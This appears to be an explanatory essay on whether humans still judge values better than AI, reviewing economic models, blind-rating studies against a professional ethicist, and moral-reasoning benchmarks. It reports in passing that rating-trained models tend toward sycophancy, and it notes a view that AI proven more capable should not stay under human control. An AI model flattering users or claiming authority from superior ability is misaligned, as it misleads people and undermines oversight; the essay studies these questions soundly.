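# Do Humans Still Make Better Value Judgments Than AI?

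## What would it mean for humans to keep an advantage in value judgments?

A value judgment concerns what is right, good, fair or more important, rather than what the facts are. "The younger patient should get this kidney" is a value judgment, while "this kidney will probably last fifteen years" is a forecast. Most decisions need both, and a popular way to divide the work is to have machines make the forecasts and humans make the value judgments. This usually rests on the belief that people make better value judgments than machines do, or are at least less far behind them there than in forecasting. Researchers can now test that belief because AI systems answer moral questions in fluent prose.

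### The split between facts and values

In *How to Define the Enduring Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) separates factual tasks from value judgments. If an AI could diagnose cancer from a test result better than a doctor, he writes, you would take the AI in a second. He expects factual tasks to go the way of chess, where for some years a good player with a good computer beat either alone, but the best computer now wins by itself. He considers "What's the right thing to do here?" a human question, and his examples include immigration policy and a quarrel between someone who wants to play music and someone who wants quiet. Machines might apply the rules once people have worked them out, and send hard cases back to people, but he thinks the fundamental value judgments "will likely remain our domain".

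*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, by the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), formalises the idea. A decision maker chooses an action $x$ without knowing the state of the world $\theta$, and the payoff $u(x,\theta)$ depends on both. A prediction is a signal $s$ that refines the probabilities of the possible states, and the best action maximises the expected payoff, $\int u(x,\theta)\,dF(\theta \mid s)$. The paper examines how people come to know $u$, which textbooks take as given, and calls the work of finding out "judgment". For example, a machine may report that a mass in a patient's liver has a two-in-three chance of being benign, but somebody still has to decide how bad a needless biopsy is compared with a missed cancer.

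Judgment in this sense is not quite the same as value judgment. A bank's loss from refusing an honest customer's card depends partly on a fact, how many such customers leave, and partly on how much the bank minds having embarrassed them. Still, $u$ includes those values, and the 2019 model leaves $u$ to people by assumption. A footnote reads, "we assume that only humans can do judgment". The economists defended this at the time by arguing that no AI had a way to work out a utility function that resides with humans.

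The assumption has become harder to hold since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. In a later model, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, divide judgment into spotting an opportunity and knowing which action pays. They remark that generative AI "provides aspects of both types", which leaves open how much of each it provides. Agrawal still maintained in an interview that summer that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs, according to the summary of Euchner and Agrawal (2025), in *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, disagree. They write that AI systems take over the capacities such economic models reserve for humans as the systems learn to plan and act on their own. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) takes a middle position on research. It argues that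 people remain comparatively strong at choosing important questions and connecting science to human needs and values, but that these are "present tendencies rather than permanent boundaries", and that demonstrated competence should decide who does what.

AI's general progress does not settle who is right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that AI has broadly passed human experts on tasks that are bounded, well specified and possible to evaluate. Moral questions are often hard to evaluate, because people who disagree about the answer will also disagree about how to grade it.

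Schneier, for his part, does not quite claim that people are better at values. His reason for keeping them in charge is that questions of value have no single right answer, and if no answer were better than any other, nobody could have an advantage in finding it. Talk of an advantage makes sense only if people can get values wrong. Matt Prewitt (2024), in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, thinks they can. Unless morality is a matter of groundless preference, he argues, the moral judgments people make are not necessarily sound, and a machine could do better than people without being perfect. (He also doubts that anyone could ever establish that it had.)

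### What goes into a verdict

Suppose two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has waited six years. Patient B is younger and would probably get more years of life from it. Whoever decides has to notice these considerations, meaning the features of the case that count for or against an answer, and ignore features that don't count, such as the day of the week. Then they have to weigh the six years of waiting against the extra years of life. After that they reach a verdict, for example that patient A should get the kidney.

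Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, use a slightly longer list. They ask a judge to identify the morally relevant features of a case, weight them, say why each one matters, combine the reasons into an overall judgment, and name any further information worth seeking. Separating these steps is useful because a test can do some of them for whoever takes it. The usual short test cases leave out irrelevant details, use loaded verbs such as "steal" or "save", and end with a forced choice. They have already picked out the morally relevant features, so they test only the remaining steps.

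A verdict alone also doesn't show how the judge reached it. Kilov and colleagues give the example of a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. It would repeat the common mistake that division always makes numbers smaller, and nobody would call it good at mathematics. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked with Google DeepMind researchers on a plan for testing moral competence, makes a similar distinction, according to UAB Reporter (2026), between moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of the considerations that matter. A competent judge would view a lie to one's spouse differently after learning that it protected a surprise party, but not after learning that it was told on a Tuesday.

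The machines in nearly all of these studies are large language models. Developers train such a model on a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. To get a verdict, a researcher writes out a case and a question and reads the reply. Kilov and colleagues sent each of their cases to six models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3) with the same five questions they put to people, and had the models divide 100 points among the features they had named. Other researchers offer multiple-choice options, and the format can affect the answer. May and his co-authors cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to identical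 questions when the format changed from multiple choice to a brief open reply.

Some critics think it is a mistake to apply the word "judgment" to AI at all. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a model's judgment as "simply the next-token distribution conditioned on context". On this account, the model has no values of its own and nothing at stake if it is wrong, whereas a person's judgment expresses what they care about and affects their relationships and livelihood. This is a fair description of the mechanism, but it doesn't show that the model's verdicts are worse, because it also fits a model that writes a correct mathematical proof. The argument about stakes works only for the question of who should answer for a decision, which is separate from who judges well.

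### Absolute and comparative advantage

"Humans have an advantage in value judgments" can mean two things. Humans have an absolute advantage if they make better value judgments than AI. They have a comparative advantage if they give up less other work than AI does by making those judgments. Economists use comparative advantage to explain why a country can gain from trade even with a partner that makes everything more efficiently. For the same reason, people could stay useful even if a machine were better than them at everything.

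Suppose that in one hour an AI can make either 100 forecasts or 20 sound value judgments, and a person can make either 2 forecasts or 4 sound value judgments. The third row of the table shows the same AI after it has improved only at value judgments.

| | Forecasts per hour | Value judgments per hour | Forecasts given up per value judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| AI | 100 | 20 | 5 |
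| Improved AI | 100 | 400 | 0.25 |

The first AI has the absolute advantage in both tasks, but it gives up 5 forecasts for each value judgment it makes, while a human gives up only half a forecast. If a hospital needs 20 value judgments, it loses 100 forecasts by giving them to the AI and 10 by giving them to five people for an hour. Humans therefore keep the comparative advantage in value judgments, and the familiar split, in which humans make the value judgments and the AI makes the forecasts, is efficient.

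If the AI reaches 400 value judgments an hour, it gives up only a quarter of a forecast for each one, while a human still gives up half. The comparative advantage reverses once the AI passes 200 an hour, the rate at which both give up half a forecast per judgment. Humans are no worse at either task than before, but their comparative advantage is now in forecasting, so they make two forecasts an hour while the AI makes the value judgments. The theory of comparative advantage therefore doesn't guarantee that humans will do the moral part of the work.

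### What the example leaves out

The arithmetic counts the forecasts the AI gives up to make value judgments, which is right only if AI time is scarce. Unlike a person, a model can run as many copies at once. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, picture an island of millions of geniuses who never stop working and charge modest wages. Suppose an extra hour of AI time costs two dollars. The first AI's 20 value judgments then cost ten cents each, and other machines keep making the forecasts. If a person is paid twenty dollars an hour and makes 4 judgments in that time, each one costs five dollars, so the person's comparative advantage is of little help to them.

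Computing power costs money, so the older logic still partly applies. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) works out conditions under which firms would employ only machines. They would do so if AI outperformed every combination of human skills, in both production and coordination, and cost no more than people. Humans can remain employed if a group with complementary skills outperforms an AI that beats each member individually, as long as the wages they would accept do not exceed the cost of computing.

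The example also omits quality. It counts "sound" value judgments as if they were interchangeable, but in morals one bad verdict may outweigh many good ones. *UpBench* (2025), a test of AI agents on freelance jobs, compares ways of doing a job by weighing the chance of success and the value of succeeding against the cost. The AI working alone comes out ahead on cheap jobs, but as the value of a job rises, a better success rate begins to justify paying for a human. The same comparison could be applied to moral decisions. If an AI verdict cost one dollar and was sound 95 per cent of the time, and a human verdict cost 41 dollars and was sound 97 per cent of the time, the human's extra two points would cost 40 dollars. Paying for them would be worthwhile whenever a sound verdict was worth more than 2,000 dollars, as it surely is in deciding who gets a kidney. If the two percentages were swapped,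 the human would not be worth the extra cost, however much a sound verdict was worth.

The answer then depends on whether humans or AI judge better, and by how much. Cost also matters. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) shows in a formal model that people will hand some decisions to machines even where human input would have improved them. But we can't tell how much worse those decisions are without comparing the quality of human and machine judgments, which is what most of the literature tests.

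### Judging well and having the right to decide

Even a clear result about who judges better would leave open whether better judgment confers authority. The philosopher David Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what should be done, but he denies that this gives them authority over anyone. He calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy, and he asks the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The economist Bryan Caplan disagrees in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), arguing that "because I know best", when true, is a more satisfactory ground for authority than "because there are more of us". Estlund does allow expertise some role, if the claim to it is generally acceptable to the people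 who would have to obey.

People at AI companies have the same disagreement. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some people at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, think it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for humans to keep control once AI has proved better than they are at curing diseases or averting disasters. This view treats greater ability as grounds for authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected that reasoning for government in a reply reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as designing a drug, and said society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" to efficiency.

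Careless use of "advantage" hides the difference between judging better and being needed for other reasons. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) uses "comparative advantage" for three situations: a human does the work more effectively, the law or an institution requires a human, or the work loses its value if an AI does it. Only the first is about ability, and it describes an absolute advantage rather than a comparative one. In the second, the law could still require a human judge even if a machine gave better verdicts.

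### Four yardsticks and no answer key

Measuring skill at moral judgment requires a standard for what makes one judgment better than another. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar find in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments, a test that cannot reveal when a model judges better than the people it is compared with. Studies that compare people with models mostly measure consistency, bias, persuadability and agreement with experts.

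Consistency is the easiest standard to measure. A judge who gives the kidney to patient A on Monday and to patient B on Friday, when nothing has changed, has made at least one mistake. But consistency doesn't guarantee good judgment, since a judge who always favours the richer patient is also consistent.

Researchers test for bias by checking whether verdicts change with something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options, so they must first decide what shouldn't matter. For example, many people judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from not acting. Psychologists call this omission bias, but some moral philosophers defend the distinction, so researchers who count it as an error are taking a side in a moral dispute.

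It isn't obvious how easily an AI should be persuaded. It shouldn't give way to a user who merely repeats himself, but it also shouldn't hold out against a good argument. Interpreting a score that counts changes of mind therefore requires considering the quality of the arguments that caused them.

That leaves the experts, who disagree with one another and may share the errors of their time and place. It is also unclear how to recognise them. When Kilov and colleagues had 586 members of the public compare answers to new moral cases, professional philosophers' answers did no better than other people's. The philosophers may have had no edge, or the public may have been unable to see it. We would need an independent standard of good moral judgment to tell which, and we turned to experts because we lacked one.

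## Do people rate moral advice from AI above advice from humans?

In several studies since 2023, researchers have asked readers to compare moral answers from OpenAI's models with answers from students, members of the public or a professional ethicist, without telling them who wrote each one. Readers have usually found the AI's answers about as good as the human ones or slightly better, but it is less clear what they liked about them.

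### The moral Turing test

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a computer passes if the people questioning it can't tell its answers from a human's. In 2000, Colin Allen and two colleagues proposed a moral version, in which the questions are about right and wrong. They saw that a machine could fail it by answering too well, since unusually good answers would also give it away. So they also suggested a comparative version, in which a judge says whose answers are more moral and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

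Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran a simplified form of both versions with GPT-4 in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They recruited a sample that resembled US adults in age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed the answers of 286 people (the abstract says 299). Everyone read the same ten pairs of short passages about why some act was or wasn't wrong. Half the acts did harm, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and half only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. In each pair, an undergraduate had written one passage and GPT-4 the other. Participants first compared the passages on ten qualities, with no hint that a computer was involved. The researchers then told them that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked them to guess which one.

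For each quality, a participant's score was the number of pairs in which they preferred GPT-4 minus the number in which they preferred the student. The median participant favoured GPT-4 by 3 on intelligence, by 2 on rationality and agreement with the passage, and by 1 on trustworthiness, virtue, fairness and being a better person. Compassion, emotion and bias showed no reliable difference. Averaged over all ten qualities, the median lead was 1.4 out of a possible 10. The effect size (r = 0.64) counts as large, but it mostly reflects how consistently participants favoured GPT-4, and the margins were small. A lead of 3, for example, could mean preferring GPT-4 in six pairs, the student in three and neither in one.

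Only seven participants had suspected that a machine was involved before the researchers mentioned one. Once they knew, 80 per cent of participants picked out GPT-4's passage more than half the time, and most said that word choice and length had helped them. GPT-4 therefore failed the original test, though it passed the comparative one.

This study provides little evidence about how GPT-4 compares with people who have thought hard about ethics. The human passages came from 68 students in an introductory philosophy course, who could write as little as a few sentences. The selection did favour the humans, since two raters picked the best student passages, whereas GPT-4's were its first attempts.

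The cases were also easy. In the robbery pair, both passages condemn the robber. The student wrote that he "hurt an innocent man", while GPT-4 cited the victim's right to safety and autonomy and added that the money would feed a cycle of addiction. When two passages reach the same verdict, a preference for one shows which explanation people like more, but it can't show whose verdicts are better.

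### A professional ethicist as the opponent

Two other groups of researchers tested AI against a stronger opponent, Kwame Anthony Appiah. He is a professor of philosophy and law at New York University and answers readers' moral dilemmas in his *New York Times* column, The Ethicist.

Danica Dillion and colleagues, from the University of North Carolina and the Allen Institute for AI, ran two studies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 US adults in the first study rated GPT-3.5-turbo's moral explanations as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than other people's. In the second study, 900 people rated advice from Appiah and from GPT-4o on 50 dilemmas from the column. They judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but the two did not differ significantly in nuance.

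Some of those columns may have appeared before GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model could have learned from Appiah's own answers. Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published between May and August 2023, after their version of GPT-4 was trained. One letter came from a man whose trust fund pays him $25,000 a month. He had let his spouse believe for 15 years that he earned the money as a consultant, and he wondered whether to confess. GPT-4 pointed out that the spouse, a doctor with long hours, might have chosen to work less if they had known about the money, and encouraged him to tell the truth.

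Terwiesch and Meincke, both at the Wharton School, also tried to keep style from affecting the comparison. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate and adjusted their instructions until its answers matched his in length and layout. Three groups then judged the advice without knowing who had written it: people recruited online, Wharton MBA students, and a panel of 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi. Some raters scored the usefulness of one piece of advice at a time, from 1 to 7, while others saw both pieces and chose the more useful one.

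| Raters | Appiah's average score | GPT-4's average score | Choices in favour of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 5.05 | 5.06 | 311 of 517 (60%) |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 135 of 263 (51%) |
| Expert panel | 4.94 | 4.92 | 61 of 110 (55%) |

The scores are nearly identical, and only the online participants showed a statistically significant preference when they had to choose. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), a later analysis, puts that preference at 59.6 per cent. It also finds that the experts' choices are compatible with their preferring GPT-4 anywhere from about a third to three quarters of the time, so the results do not establish that experts are indifferent between the two.

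### What changes when readers suspect a machine

These comparisons hid who wrote the advice, but people who ask a chatbot for advice know they are talking to one. Meincke and colleagues ran a larger experiment using the same 20 dilemmas, with 642 people recruited online and randomly assigned to three groups. The first group saw only the dilemmas and were asked whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT; they chose the AI 27.4 per cent of the time. The second group read both pieces of advice, labelled by source, and found GPT-4's more useful in 46.8 per cent of cases. The third group read the same advice without labels and chose GPT-4's in 53.7 per cent of cases.

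It is tempting to say that people warmed to the AI once they had seen its work. But the question changed as well. The first group said whom they would want advice from, and the others said which text was more useful, so some of the jump from 27 to 47 per cent may come from the wording. The comparison between the second and third groups is cleaner, because they read identical advice and answered the same question. Naming the authors cost GPT-4 about seven percentage points. (The blind result also suggests that the AI's lead is smaller than the first study's 59.6 per cent.)

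*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) examined whether people can tell an AI's moral answers from a human's. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, the University of Geneva and the École normale supérieure in Paris, collected yes-or-no answers with short justifications to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two early GPT-3.5 models. Another 153 people read these answers, said whether they agreed, and guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, with a small payment for every correct guess. They were right 64 per cent of the time when the human answers were mixed with the older model's and 71 per cent of the time with the newer model's. The paper appeared in August 2026, but the researchers had posted a first version, *The Moral Turing Test*, in 2024, and both models are older than GPT-4.

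Participants agreed more with the human answers on questions with no moral stakes. They agreed more with the AI's answers on "personal" dilemmas, which involve harming someone directly, for instance by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five others. This preference was statistically significant only for the newer model. Across all three types of scenario, participants agreed less with answers they believed came from the AI, regardless of who had written them.

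Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. However, the participants decided for themselves which answers came from AI. They may have attributed answers to AI because they disliked them, which would produce much the same data. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, a study of mental health clinicians, is open to the same explanation. The clinicians couldn't tell GPT-4's advice from expert advice in a Swedish newspaper column, but they gave higher marks for empathy and scientific quality to advice they thought an expert had written.

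The Wharton experiment doesn't have this problem, since the researchers decided who would see the names. Its seven-point gap is better evidence that some people rate advice lower because it comes from an AI. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, provides more direct testimony. Participants often refused to trust a robot's moral reasoning even when its advice matched their own view. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

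A person may therefore prefer an AI's advice when they don't know who wrote it and still not want to ask an AI. Blind ratings are a better guide to the quality of advice than willingness to ask an AI, because prejudice about the author is not evidence about the advice.

### Persuasiveness

Appiah himself has offered an explanation for the results. In Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* (2026), Terwiesch recalls that Appiah put them down to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average" through its broad training. Terwiesch agrees with him. (He also says that the experiment took the fun out of reading the column, and he has stopped.)

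*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a response in *Scientific Reports* to a study Aharoni and colleagues had published there, argues that participants rewarded GPT-4's writing style rather than its reasoning. Aharoni's group does not seem to have published a reply, but they had already conceded part of the point in their original paper. They had capped the length of GPT-4's passages, which still averaged 405 characters against the students' 324, and they had not matched the wording. They also argued that style and content are hard to separate, since readers use word choice to work out what a passage means. For future studies, they suggested matching the length more closely, or even having both sides express their moral views in pictures.

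The ratings give the objection some support. GPT-4's biggest lead was on intelligence, which formal vocabulary can easily suggest, and it had no lead on compassion. In Dillion's second study, GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah. This language could explain part of its advantage, though The Decoder reports it wasn't the only factor.

Garcia and colleagues came closest to testing the style objection. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite the older model's answers to be shorter and contain typos, like the human answers. Participants then spotted the AI less than 60 per cent of the time, and they no longer leaned towards its answers on personal dilemmas. This is only weak support for the objection, because participants hadn't clearly preferred this model's answers before the rewriting either. In the unedited answers, neither length nor typos predicted whether people agreed. These features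 affected who people thought had written an answer, but had little visible effect on whether they found it acceptable.

The Wharton studies count against the simplest form of the objection. GPT-4 did about as well as Appiah even though its answers were no longer than his and imitated his manner. Readers also seem to have paid attention to what the advice said. On four of the 20 dilemmas, people who had read the AI's advice were less likely to choose the AI than people who had read no advice. These dilemmas were less emotional, such as whether you may move unattended beach gear, and Appiah had told the reader plainly what to do while GPT-4 stayed abstract. But Meincke and colleagues accept that their raters judged the substance and the writing together. Smooth writing can make a weak argument look strong, and copying Appiah's format doesn't prevent that.

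A better experiment would vary style and reasoning separately, by putting the students' reasons into GPT-4's prose and GPT-4's reasons into the students' prose, and having people rate all four combinations. If the ratings depended on the prose rather than the reasons, the objection would be right. Until somebody does this, it seems fair to say style explains some of the AI's lead over the undergraduates, but nobody knows how much.

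### The "cultural average"

Appiah's other suggestion would apply even if every answer were written in the same plain style. A language model learns from an enormous number of writers. If its advice is near the middle of those writers' views, most raters will find little to object to, because they share the writers' culture. One of Aharoni's ten questions asked participants which response they agreed with more.

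Training may push models further in this direction. Developers commonly have people rate a model's replies, then adjust the model to produce more of the kind people liked. Terwiesch and Meincke think this probably discourages controversial statements, and that GPT-4's strong ratings might be a direct result. A model trained to please raters has an advantage when advice is judged by ratings.

A little evidence suggests that AI can go too far in pleasing users. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), three of the co-authors rated replies to 20 recent posts on a Reddit forum about self-discipline. They scored GPT-4o above the top-rated human comment on every measure of quality, including how effective and how respectful the advice was. They also found it more sycophantic, or more inclined to side with the user whatever the merits. Ratings from three people who knew the research question are weak evidence,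 but the main study had shown the same pattern.

Average ratings also put bold advice at a disadvantage. Terwiesch and Meincke give the example of one piece of advice that everybody rates 5 out of 7 and a more challenging one that some readers rate 7 and others rate 1. If the readers split evenly, the challenging advice averages 4 and ranks lower. Yet a person with a real dilemma might gain more from hearing it, because they can ignore it if it doesn't help.

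The cultural average can still be good advice, because averaging can cancel out some of the effects of individual people's blind spots and bad days. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, sees the breadth of the training as a strength. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, he says that a human can learn from only so many books and social experiences, and he considers the moral reasoning of language models "way better" than an average person's. But averaging only removes mistakes that differ from person to person. If most people in a culture think that some cruelty is fine, the average and the raters' judgments will both reflect that view, so a blind rating can't detect the error.

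### How much weight the ratings can bear

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, told Scientific American that raters who read quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about at length, and that it would be wrongheaded to trust their average opinion over his. Timings from the first Wharton study give this objection some support. Online participants who chose between two answers took a median of 29 minutes to complete about ten dilemmas and a questionnaire. They therefore had less than three minutes per dilemma, which was enough time to read the letter and two replies of more than 300 words but left little time to think about them.

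Marcus's point applies less to the expert panel, who took longer and think about ethics professionally. If Appiah's advice were far better in ways that such people can recognise, they should have scored it well above GPT-4's. They gave it 4.94 and GPT-4's 4.92. With only six experts, though, a half-point lead could easily have failed to show up in the scores. The pooled scores of all three groups are more precise, and make it unlikely that readers favoured Appiah by more than about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale.

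These studies show that people do not see a large human advantage in short written advice on everyday dilemmas, even when the human is a distinguished philosopher. The superiority of human moral advice therefore can't be treated as obvious to everyone, though readers may miss an advantage that exists. The experiment by Kilov and colleagues raises the same possibility, because the public did not prefer philosophers' answers there either.

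The ratings can't show that the AI's verdicts are right or that its advice worked. Terwiesch and Meincke would have liked to ask the people who had written to the column, but the letters were anonymous, so strangers had to imagine themselves in the writers' place. Nobody found out whether the man with the trust fund told his spouse or, if he did, whether he was glad. Giving good advice in a newspaper also differs from deciding who gets a kidney, where somebody has to choose one patient and describing both sides well isn't enough.

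These studies also tested old models. The newest model compared with Appiah is GPT-4o, from 2024, and the comparisons with students and survey participants used even older ones. The study of Reddit advice, *When AI Gives Advice*, also used GPT-5, in August 2025. Later models may well write more persuasively and reason better, and either would raise their ratings. Zhu and Lazar (2026) study newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* They compare the moral considerations a model identifies with lists that philosophers wrote, so a model gets no credit for being pleasant to read.

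## How does AI compare with philosophers and judges?

When a reader prefers one piece of moral advice to another, we don't learn which part of it was better. The preferred advice may have raised a consideration the other missed, weighed the considerations more sensibly, or just ended more clearly. Some researchers have compared these parts separately. Others have compared AI with philosophers and judges, who make value judgments for a living.

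### Five skills, compared in pairs

Kilov and colleagues tested the five skills on their list in two experiments. In the first, six models and 22 members of the public answered 12 short cases from earlier research. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs, judging which "participant" had done better at each skill, from spotting the morally relevant features to identifying further information that might matter.

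The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which works much like a chess rating. It gives each contestant a score $\beta$, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one will beat the other. The chance that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

The researchers set the human score at zero. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for spotting relevant features, which means a reader would prefer its answer to the human one about 58 per cent of the time.

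Every model did significantly better than the humans on at least one of the five skills, and none did significantly worse on any. GPT-4o did significantly better on four. The models were strongest at spotting features and at asking for more information. They were weaker at explaining why features matter, where only GPT-4o was ahead of the humans, and at drawing conclusions, where only Llama 3.3 was ahead.

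Kilov and colleagues point out that this test was easy. The cases had been published, so the models might have seen them during training, and their writers had already cut most irrelevant details. For the second experiment, the researchers took 30 stories from an unpublished collection of 351, had GPT-4o rework them (partly to remove morally loaded wording), and asked a moral philosopher to choose the best 12. These stories mixed relevant facts with irrelevant details. The same six models answered them, as did another 22 members of the public and 12 professional philosophers. 586 people then compared the answers.

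The table shows how often each contestant's answer should beat the public's at spotting relevant features, calculated from the published scores. "No clear difference" means the gap was not statistically significant.

| | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
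| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Philosophers | not tested | no clear difference |

This time, three models did worse than the public at spotting what matters, and two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, also did worse at weighting it. The paper calls this a "striking reversal", which seems a little strong, because readers would still prefer even Claude's list of features in about two cases out of five, and the other three models didn't fall significantly behind. No model differed clearly from the public on explaining reasons or reaching conclusions, and Gemini was better than the public at asking for missing information. Overall, the models lost their lead, and some fell modestly behind at spotting what matters, a skill that published cases barely test.

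The cause of the drop is unclear. The new cases had more irrelevant detail, but they were also new to the models, their wording gave fewer hints, and the human opponents changed. Since the human score is zero by definition in both experiments, better human answers in the second would have lowered every model's score even if the models had answered just as well as before. To isolate the effect of irrelevant detail, researchers would need to give the same people and models the same cases with and without it.

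### How strong was the human side?

Each case drew four to six answers from the public, and the researchers kept the one with the most substantial and persuasive reasoning. This was reasonable, since some people write only a word or two. For each model, they used the first answer it gave. The models' answers were therefore compared with the best of about five human answers, which makes their success in the first experiment more impressive and their failure in the second less damning. A randomly chosen person would usually give a worse answer than the ones used in the comparison.

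The selection also affects the comparison between philosophers and the public. The philosophers worked in university departments and specialised in analytic moral philosophy. The researchers expected them to do better than the public, but they didn't do significantly better on any of the five skills. Their best result was in drawing conclusions, where readers would prefer their answer about 52 per cent of the time.

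But each case had only three answers from philosophers to choose from, compared with about five from the public. If answers vary equally within both groups and follow a bell curve, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above its group's mean, and the best of three is 0.85 above. The average philosopher could therefore be about a third of a standard deviation better than the average member of the public, and the chosen answers would still be equally good on average. The people who chose the public's answers also worked in a moral and political theory research group, so the selection already reflected some philosophical judgment. The study shows that a good lay answer can satisfy readers as well as a philosopher's can, but not that philosophical training is useless.

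The raters' judgments are also open to doubt. On average, 72 or 73 per cent of them agreed on which answer in a pair was better. That is only about 8 or 9 points above chance, since the majority in a group of eight people tossing coins would average about 64 per cent. Kilov and colleagues also admit that differences of style may have influenced the raters, and that an answer that missed a feature at the first step contained less material for every later step. All 12 cases concerned relations between individuals, so they don't show how anyone would handle a question of public policy.

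The paper was published in July 2026, but the newest model it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dates from early 2025. Claude was the worst of the six at spotting features in the new cases, so newer models weren't consistently better at this. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the leading models of late 2026.

### Marking answers against a list

If the public can't reliably recognise good moral reasoning, experts could write down in advance what a good answer should contain. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people to do this for 1,000 dilemmas. About two thirds had doctorates, and the rest had professional experience related to moral philosophy. In some dilemmas a person wants advice, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. In others an AI has to decide how to act. For example, a research agent could get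 scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

For each dilemma, an expert wrote a scoring rubric with at least 20 criteria, and a second expert reviewed it. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically harmful) to 3 (critically important). Altogether, the experts produced 23,018 criteria.

Suppose a rubric for the kidney decision had four criteria. A good answer should consider patient A's six years of waiting (weight 3), compare how many years of life each patient would gain (2), and say what the hospital should tell the patient who doesn't get the kidney (1). It should not recommend selling the kidney to the highest bidder (−3). An answer that meets every criterion except comparing the years of life earns 3 points for discussing the wait, 1 for addressing what to tell the other patient, and 3 for not recommending a sale. That is 7 of the 9 available points, or 78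 out of 100. No criterion covers who should get the kidney, so an answer can score well with either verdict if it considers the right things.

Another model, GPT-oss-120b, checks whether an answer meets each criterion, because marking thousands of answers by hand would be slow. In its worst category, it scored 76 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with human markers.

*MoReBench* mainly scored the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. The 14 models it tested, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, satisfied an average of 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48 per cent of those about logically integrating conflicting considerations. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27 per cent on the latter, and the Chinese model Qwen3-235B scored 65. In a case about AI chess tutors, Gemini did not mention that students who rely on a tutor may stop thinking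 for themselves and so play worse in the next tournament.

The gap between Gemini and Qwen may partly reflect the length of the text being assessed rather than the quality of the moral reasoning. Qwen's developers let users see its full reasoning, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic generally show a summary, and a shorter text has fewer chances to meet a criterion. Length could also explain why small models often beat larger ones from the same company. Chiu and colleagues suggest that small models have to write out steps that large ones can do internally.

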